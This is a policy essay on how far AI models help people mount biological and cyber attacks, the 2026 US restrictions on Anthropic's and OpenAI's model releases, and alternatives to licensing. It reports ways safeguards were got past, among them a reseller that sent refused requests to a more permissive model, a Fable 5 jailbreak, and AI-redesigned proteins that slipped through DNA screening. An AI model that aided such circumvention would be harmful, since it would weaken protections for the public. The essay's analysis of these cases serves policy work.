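Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by having biologists with doctorates write plans for virology work. Those who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete plan. Those who used the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so the differences between models may partly reflect chance.

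People who know some biology may gain more from AI than beginners do. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post responding to the laboratory trial, argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. One reason to expect this, from Hong and colleagues, is that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

OpenAI found a hint of this in a 2024 trial of GPT-4. With access to the model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.88 points higher out of ten on the accuracy of their plans, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Uplift for experts is hard to measure because their abilities vary so much. One commenter on the forum post said that randomly dividing about 100 experts into two groups would deal with this. That would help, but researchers would also have to recruit the experts and decide what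 counts as success in work that nobody has done before.

In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, MCNAIR urged the company to run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. The public evidence about experts still consists mainly of written plans and companies' own judgments.

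### Trained scientists who already use AI

Some evidence about experts comes from records of people using AI at work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could also help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

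One researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safety filters blocked this work on its stronger Claude models, so the researcher used only two of the weakest. Anthropic estimated that Claude gave limited help, mostly with routine data analysis and the study's design.

Another user had the much more capable Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The model took about an hour to write it, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. The filters did not block the application. They also allowed most of the work in two cases involving toxins, because Anthropic had designed them mainly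 to stop beginners from making known weapons.

The fifth case shows how hard it is to keep trained people away from a model. A company that resold AI access served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. When Claude refused a request, the service sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

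These cases show that trained scientists want AI and will go to some trouble to get it, but not how much Claude helped them, because there is no comparison with the same scientists working without it. Anthropic also chose the cases and has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

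Withholding one company's model would probably do little to stop these users, since they already have training and laboratories and can switch to another supplier. The bird flu case suggests that safeguards can still reduce the quality of the help they get. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This approach is closer to the licences for people and laboratories than to a licence for a model.

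### Cybersecurity without a laboratory

Beginners gained little from AI in the first large trial on cyberattacks, even though such attacks require no laboratory work. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 for Britain's AISI. The 157 participants tried to break into test systems and find flaws in software, and half of them had AI tools.

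The uplift was not statistically significant, and participants almost never solved the harder exercises even with AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then compared human performance with that of AI agents, which use tools and carry out many steps on their own. They concluded that the agents available in April 2026 made these abilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise.

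The change came from letting AI do the work instead of advising a person. As in the on-screen biology study, beginners had limited what the models achieved. In biology, a model still needs someone to do most of the laboratory work, but in cybersecurity an agent can do the work itself.

Agents are also improving quickly. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

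Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws by itself in almost every piece of software the company tried. The model also did well in cryptography, a field where experts often train for years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this weakness.

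One Anthropic researcher worked with the model, mostly managing the project while AI agents did the research. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of mathematics that HAWK uses. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the estimated work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million.

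No one was using HAWK to protect real systems, and the larger versions remain impractical to break. The researcher was also far from a novice. But the case is strong evidence that a model can replace specialist knowledge for someone with a general technical education. Critics of licensing doubt that a model can do this in biology.

Checking the result required much less expertise than finding it, because the researcher could run the attack and see whether it worked. Another of Anthropic's results was harder to check. Mythos Preview spent about a week developing a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The attack was far too large to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, warns that models are even better at producing convincing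 false results than real ones, so human attention may matter more than ever.

This problem matters less to many attackers than to scientists. A criminal does not need to understand why an attack works, and can usually find out quickly whether it does. A beginner in a biology laboratory may wait days for a result and then not know whether a failure came from the model's advice, the materials or a careless mistake.

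Some evidence suggests that criminals are already benefiting from AI. In its September report, Anthropic describes individuals who attacked many victims in operations that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. None of the cyber cases involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

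However, the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a peer-reviewed study that found criminals were experimenting with AI but gaining little from it. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. Most criminals may have gained little so far while a few have gained a lot.

### How much expertise still limits harm

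A lack of expertise is still a serious obstacle for biology beginners, but the best evidence comes from models that are now more than a year old. Bad advice caused some of the failures that looked like missing skill, and such failures are probably becoming less common. Controlling models would give some protection here, but nobody can say how much until someone repeats the laboratory trial with current models.

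Trained biologists already have much of the expertise that beginners lack. AI can save them time and may help them with unfamiliar work, but no public laboratory trial has measured how much it helps them. The danger they pose probably depends more on materials, organisation and willingness to attempt an attack than on access to a particular model. Checks on people, laboratories and the most specialised tools therefore look more useful than a general model licence.

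In **cybersecurity**, a lack of expertise limits harm much less than it did a year ago. Defences still matter, and attackers still need a target and a motive, but an AI agent can now supply much of the skill they lack. The fifth premise is strongest here because keeping the most capable models from attackers denies them skill as well as information, though only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

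## What happened when the United States began to control model releases

People had argued about licensing for three years before the US government first used its power to control a language model. In June 2026, officials forced Anthropic to shut off two models and then got OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI, and much of what the officials did remains secret, but the episode is the best available evidence of how an American government might use a power to block releases.

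### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it decided for itself which organisations could use the model to look for software flaws. OpenAI did the same in a similar programme called Daybreak. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it he told several agencies to produce two things within 60 days:

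- **A classified benchmark** of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- **A voluntary framework** under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

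The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. The order also does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Developers could also decline to take part.

Under the order, nothing in the section on model releases authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite that section to impose one, but it does not stop them from using other laws, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

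According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive required the company to have a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States or employed by Anthropic, could use Claude Mythos 5 or its public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

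Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

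Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had not expected the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20 at first. The limited launch took place on 26 June, and the administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

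The government then extended this practice to other models. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials would choose which companies got early access to future releases. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals for releases.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but shared its details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for its release on 1 September. On 30 October the government told the group that it would withhold all 30 relevant records, 60 pages in total.

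The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have a covered model before its release. The last of these is dated 17 September, so officials were still clearing individual partners almost seven weeks after they finished the framework. The list does not show which companies or models were involved.

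At the end of September, six companies signed safety commitments at the White House. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any way to enforce them. As of early December, the framework still appears to be unpublished.

### Which parts of a licence were missing

The controls on Anthropic were a licence requirement, because the company could not legally go ahead without permission. But OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, and a developer can legally ignore the August framework.

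| Part of a proper licensing system | Anthropic's models, June | GPT-5.6, June and July | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal ban on acting without permission | Yes, on access by foreign nationals | No | No |
| Criteria that applicants can read in advance | None | None | Only for participating companies |
| A time limit on the decision | None announced | None announced | Up to 30 days for the government's access; no known limit after that |
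| Reasons for the decision | A letter without details of the security concern | None published | Unknown |
| A route of appeal | No special procedure | No formal decision to appeal against | None in the executive order |
| A power to withdraw permission | Yes, stated in writing | Only by using another law | Only by using another law |

Refusing would have been risky, however, because the officials making the request had just shut down a competitor's product. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's process (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI called its compliance a "short-term step" and the best route to a broad launch, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

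In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the result as licensing in all but name. That fairly describes the effect, although nobody knows what would happen to a company that refused to take part. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but it still lost permission to offer the model.

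The most serious gap is the lack of published criteria. A drug company knows roughly what its trials have to show before it spends money on them, whereas a developer outside the framework cannot find out whether its next model is covered. There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret, but probably not all of it. Publishing the benchmark could help developers train for it, and the government says it draws the names of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to check whether they face a review.

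The lack of an appeal matters almost as much. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The June letter also had fewer internal checks than an ordinary export licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but they did not have to approve the letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

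### Whether the government was right to act

Several of the harshest critics accept that the government had a real problem. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, calls the security concerns legitimate in *What Should Be Done*, a June post on Hyperdimensional, and blames people who had spent the previous year dismissing them. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. Even Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it follows a clear and fair process set out in law.

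The disagreement is about what officials knew on 12 June. They were apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards on Fable 5. Amazon had raised concerns, and the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had made its own assessment, which it has not published.

Anthropic gave a very different account, saying that the technique essentially asked the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and had not found one. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly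 all new frontier models.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its main claim was easy to test. Somebody could have given the same task to Fable 5 with the jailbreak and to a rival model without one, then compared the results. If both found the same flaws, the shutdown protected almost nobody. If Fable 5 produced working attacks that no other public model could, shutting it down for 18 days might have prevented real harm. The government could have published the results without revealing the jailbreak method.

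Anthropic added safeguards before the controls ended, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, so the pressure may have had some effect. Axios noted that it was unclear how the company had addressed the original concern. Meanwhile, people who had been using the models to find and repair security flaws, including users in allied countries, had lost access to them.

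### Discretion and favouritism

Conner's main objection is that officials who decide case by case, in secret, can reward friends and punish enemies. He imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election but denies it to the Democratic National Committee, or that holds up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model will say about politics as a condition of its release.

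These cases are hypothetical, but relations between the administration and Anthropic were already hostile. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and said some people suspected deliberate targeting.

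OpenAI's treatment two weeks later is evidence against the simplest version of that suspicion. Both companies faced restrictions, though OpenAI's were milder, consisting of a request and a limited launch rather than a legal order that switched off a product already in use. That difference could reflect favouritism, or it could reflect timing, since Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the jailbreak and GPT-5.6 was not. Without published reasons, nobody outside the process can tell which, so even an official who decided fairly could not prove it.

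A statute that required published criteria, written reasons and court review could greatly reduce this problem but would not remove it. No test gives a clear answer on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so any licensing system has to rely on expert discretion, and an official could present a biased decision as a close technical judgment. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security.

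### Refusal and delay

Ball objects that officials who do not know what a safe model looks like will always refuse. In late June he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval to broadly release a model as capable as Mythos. He predicted that the answer to every request would be "no" until somebody wrote a standard.

The prediction was too strong. Within two weeks the government had lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6, although it had published no standard. Without published criteria, the public cannot tell from an approval whether a model is safe. Officials may have been satisfied by better safeguards, or they may have given in to commercial pressure.

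Ball also argues that delay is unusually expensive in this industry. A developer recovers much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and prices fall. Suppose a model earns all its profit evenly over four months, about the average time an open-weight model has needed to catch up in 2026. A 12-day delay would then cost a tenth of the profit, a 30-day delay would cost a quarter, and a review of six to ten months, as for a drug, would cost all of it.

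This calculation exaggerates the loss in some cases. OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 to some customers during its 12-day wait. If every American developer faces the same wait, none of them loses ground to another. They would still lose ground to Chinese developers, a risk the consultancy Stratfor raised in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Ball had a personal interest because he was about to join OpenAI, which he acknowledged in the post.

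How much a review delays a release depends largely on when the review starts. OpenAI's month of meetings with officials took place before the launch, so the meetings may have caused little delay. A regulator with published criteria could do most of its work while the company was still training and testing the model, as *Certified Safe* proposes. A deadline would also help remedy the delays of licensing without a statute.

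A statute would do less to address two other points. Officials usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for benefits they prevented, which gives any licensing agency a reason to be slow. Ball also thinks developers learn to make safeguards both strong and usable only by watching large numbers of people use them. A limited release to 20 companies provides some of that experience, but those companies are vetted and are probably the customers least likely to attack the safeguards.

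### Protection for large companies

Opponents of AI regulation often suspect that the biggest developers want it because it keeps out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Dario Amodei's November proposals for regulating frontier developers as "regulatory capture". Guha and colleagues had made a similar point about licensing in 2023, when OpenAI and others were asking for it.

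The events of 2026 support this suspicion only in part. The government restricted two of the largest American developers, and both objected. But keeping the framework secret does favour established companies, because start-ups cannot prepare for requirements they have never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read the rules were large and that officials had largely left out open-source developers. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about the industry's influence on the framework.

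Limited releases can also favour large customers. A bank or software company on the government's list gets a powerful tool for finding its own security flaws weeks before a smaller rival gets access. Ball worries more generally that the organisations officials trust are likely to be ones that already have a lot of economic and political power.

Publishing the rules would remove the advantage of having read them, but not the fixed cost of an application. If an application cost $10 million, it would take 0.1 per cent of a large laboratory's $10 billion annual research budget and a third of a start-up's $30 million budget. This disadvantage to small developers is a fault of licensing itself. Exempting them would fix it but would miss some dangerous models, such as the hypothetical distilled model that carried more risk than the large laboratory's.

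The framework may already have a similar gap. Joe Allen of Protect Democracy writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that it covers certain models whose developers do not release the code. If that is right, open-weight developers avoid the burden of review, and the framework does not protect the public from their models.

### The shortage of expert staff

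A licensing agency has to understand the models it judges. When asked who had assessed the risks of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small group within the Commerce Department. But Ball wrote that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after the Mythos announcement and could not communicate with other agencies. Senior officials had also fired CAISI's new head, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him.

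Both accounts could be true, since the order may have ended before June, but together they give little reason to trust the assessment. Ball added that nobody he knew in the administration had worked on frontier AI. Trump said in September that these models were so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to examine them.

Britain's AISI shows that a government can build a capable testing team, and the NSA already employs many cyberattack specialists. The American shortage therefore looks more like a political choice than a fixed limit, at least in cybersecurity. The shortage would be harder to solve across every danger a general licence might cover. Ball doubts that civil service pay and purchasing rules will ever let an agency compete with AI companies for staff and computing power, and would prefer that private auditors do most of the checking.

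Disclosure rules and audits also need experts, but a shortage of experts does more damage under licensing. A regulator with too few people to read companies' reports may miss something, while one with too few people to decide applications has to keep every product in the queue waiting or approve models it has not properly examined.

### Legal authority and free speech

The government based the June controls on the *Export Control Reform Act* of 2018 and a rule about foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies several ways in which the controls were new. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering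 a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked the power to control it.

The order's breadth was also new. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown thought, however, that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

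An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the controls soon afterwards, which may have left the court with little to decide. In an article on the executive order, Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. That may be true of a formal system, but Anthropic complied with the directive within hours and negotiated, and the restrictions ended before most lawsuits would have got started. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release also has a strong reason not to sue.

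Before any of this happened, Mark and Scher concluded in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that approval regulation would need a new act of Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized any power of great economic or political importance that an agency claims. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

A statute would still have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the encryption case of the 1990s, a panel of judges found that requiring a licence to publish source code violated free speech.

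Mark and Scher think a model licence would probably survive such a challenge. They read the encryption ruling as protecting code that people use to communicate, but not code that only instructs a machine. On that view, the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which no human can understand by reading them. But the ruling was never binding, and the question remains open.

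Even if courts treated a model as speech, Mark and Scher expect them to see licensing as an administrative restraint, which is easier to defend than a direct ban on publishing particular ideas. Procedural safeguards would then be crucial. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that the applicant must get a prompt court decision. The arrangements of 2026 offered none of these safeguards. Placing the burden of proof on the government would also conflict with drug-style licensing, which requires the applicant to prove safety.

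The constitutional objection therefore probably does not rule out licensing, but it is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. Publishing weights looks more like publishing a document, and researchers use weights to study how models work. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers seems closer to providing an ordinary commercial service.

### The same episode under a statute

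Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. For example, such a law, if in force in June 2026, could have let officials suspend a model for 14 days if they gave the developer their evidence. It could also have required an independent laboratory to check that evidence and a judge to approve any extension.

On 12 June the officials would have had to show Anthropic the jailbreak and explain which dangerous ability it unlocked. The laboratory could have run the same task on Fable 5 and a rival model within a few days. If the results had been similar, Anthropic could have had the model back before the end of the month. If Fable 5 had been much more dangerous, the judge could have extended the suspension, and other developers would have learned what to avoid. OpenAI could have planned its launch around a known procedure,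 and the public would have had some way to check whether both companies got the same treatment.

The law would not have settled how resistant to jailbreaks a model has to be. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists all of them. If so, requiring perfect resistance would block every frontier model, while a very weak standard would make approval a formality. Congress could tell an agency to set a standard between the two, but the agency would have to decide how much effort a jailbreak should take, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate expected harm from that effort.

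Legal safeguards also take time. Lutnick's letter took effect the evening it arrived, and a procedure that required evidence and independent tests before any suspension would have been slower. The imaginary law therefore lets officials act first and justify their actions within days. It would still have given them no way to withdraw GLM-5.3, which anyone could download a few months later.

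## What could be required instead of a model licence

Licensing is worth its drawbacks only if it works better than the other things a government could require. Some of these control who uses the models, what people do with AI or what materials they can buy, rather than the models themselves. Others put duties on developers but let them release a model without asking permission. A few recent proposals add a power to block a model, and at least one of them is effectively a licence.

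### Checking who the user is

A safety filter usually has no information about who is asking a question or why. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question about how a virus enters lung cells, so the filter has to allow both or block both. Suppose 10,000 people ask such questions in a month and ten of them mean harm. Blocking everyone to stop those ten would also turn away 9,990 people with good reasons to ask.

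Under verified access, the company checks each user's identity and employer, sorts requests by how dangerous the answer could be, and answers the most dangerous kinds only for users it has approved. If it approves 9,000 of the honest users and only one of the ten attackers, it can help most of the scientists and still refuse nine attackers. The approved attacker is a worry, because someone with real credentials is probably the most capable of the ten. The Justice Department's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks would easily have passed such a check.

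A law could require AI companies to check users before giving them access to certain abilities, and could set a minimum standard for the check. The company would decide on evidence about the person rather than the model, so in effect the user, not the developer, would need a licence. Anthropic's early restrictions on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Daybreak programme already involve roughly this kind of check for cybersecurity. The legal requirement would resemble the EU's rules on explosives precursors, under which the shop checks the buyer's licence at each sale.

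Companies would gain a lot of power over who can do advanced research. Scientists who are independent or work at little-known universities might struggle to get approval. The companies would also learn a good deal about their customers' unpublished work. Determined users get around the checks, too. The reseller that Anthropic banned in May was back within days.

Verified access fails completely once somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone can then run that model without being verified. It therefore protects the public for about as long as open models take to catch up, which was three to seven months in 2026. During that period it provides most of the protection against misuse that a licence could, while still letting honest users use the model.

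### Screening DNA orders

A computer design for a virus is harmless until someone makes the virus, and most laboratories buy the DNA they need from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies screen each order against a database of dangerous sequences. If they find a match, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. Screening doesn't depend on whether the design came from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it still works after a model's weights are public.

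Screening of synthetic DNA orders has not worked very well so far. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, researchers at MIT, reported in 2024 that they had ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple tricks to disguise the orders, and that 36 had sent them. A buyer would still need considerable skill to turn the pieces into a live virus, but screening is supposed to stop the attempt earlier.

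AI can also help people disguise an order. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to redesign dozens of dangerous proteins. The new versions might still work, but their sequences looked different enough to get past some screening software. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

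If each design independently has a 3 per cent chance of getting past the software, someone who submits 20 has a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.97^20). But that person would not know which designs worked, and the supplier could call the police each time the software caught an order.

The biggest gap is that a careless supplier can undo the work of careful ones, just as GAO's investigators needed only one seller that did not check their forged licence. American policy has relied on voluntary guidance and conditions on research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the funding conditions. A law requiring every supplier to screen orders, with undercover test orders to check compliance, would be a much stronger control.

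Under such a law, the DNA supplier would decide whether to fill each order based on evidence about the sequence and the customer. AI developers would not need permission. Screening would not prevent cyberattacks or chemical attacks, and it would do little to stop an expert who has a machine that makes DNA or can get a pathogen from nature. But it would restrict access to materials, which specialists in biological weapons consider at least as important as information.

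### Regulating what people do with AI

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the licensing proposal of Anderljung and colleagues, he compares a model to a general-purpose tool such as a computer, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argues that a strict licence would therefore leave powerful models in the hands of a few companies and governments, which he thinks is more dangerous than letting many people have them. In a later article on California's proposed rules, he distinguished releasing a model, which means publishing a file of numbers, from deploying a product built on it, and wanted the rules to cover deployment.

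Regulating the use of AI works well when the user is a business that the regulator can locate. For example, a health regulator can require a hospital to show that its diagnostic software is accurate, whichever model the software runs on. The regulator needs no compute threshold, and the rule covers open and closed models equally.

It works much less well against people who intend mass harm. Hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, and another rule about AI will not deter someone willing to commit them. Police can sometimes arrest a plotter before an attack, but a court usually decides only after the harm, on evidence of what the person did.

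Howard's fear about concentrated power looks more reasonable after June 2026, when officials approved about 20 customers for GPT-5.6. But his concern is who should have powerful models, and it doesn't make rules on how they are used any better at stopping the worst attacks.

### Published frameworks and the EU's rules

American states have mostly required developers to disclose how they manage risks. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law is similar but gives a company 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

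These laws turn voluntary promises into legal duties, but the company still writes the promises, so it can comply easily by promising very little. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in some circumstances, SB 53 would have required only a published explanation. These laws are not licences, because nobody outside the company decides whether the model is safe enough. But they do give journalists, courts and future legislators evidence they would otherwise lack.

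The EU AI Act specifies developers' duties in the law itself. The developer of a model in the top tier must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer needs no approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

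The EU can therefore block a model after release, based on evidence from the developer and its own tests. The top-tier rules cover open-weight models and foreign developers, so they formally apply to the Chinese models that American rules would not cover. But an order to withdraw an open-weight model cannot retrieve copies already downloaded, and a developer with no European business has little reason to pay a fine.

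### Auditors with a government licence

Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that governments should authorise private bodies to set safety standards and check developers against them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. Private bodies could change their methods faster than a government agency could.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make a version of this compulsory for the biggest companies. Its duties increase with the developer's size.

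| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above a compute threshold | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
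| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" for continuing assessment |

The yearly audit checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The verifier must report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more to say whether those fixes are enough. If a new ability makes an earlier finding wrong, the verifier must report this within a week.

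The bill does not require a report before a release. Anthropic released new versions of Mythos in June, September and November 2026, and under this timetable all three could have come out between one regular report and the next.

The bill also sets an unusual safety standard, which requires the company to reduce the danger enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass. A fixed limit on risk, like those discussed earlier, would probably rule it out. Under the bill's test, benefits to a company's customers can also outweigh danger to people who never use the model.

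Verifiers would depend for their income on the companies they judge. There is good evidence, though from a very different industry, that this can bias their reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

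The FRONTIER Act includes only part of this design. Officials could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, and could revoke its licence if models it approved fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored it. But the developer would still pick the verifier. Assigning verifiers at random would be an easy improvement, as long as there were enough qualified firms. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters caused by the models they had assessed.

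Other drafts are weaker. In October, Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico obtained and published. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the bill would let evaluators certify themselves and never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

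### An emergency order instead of a licence

The FRONTIER Act does contain a power to stop a model. The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that it will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The process has four stages:

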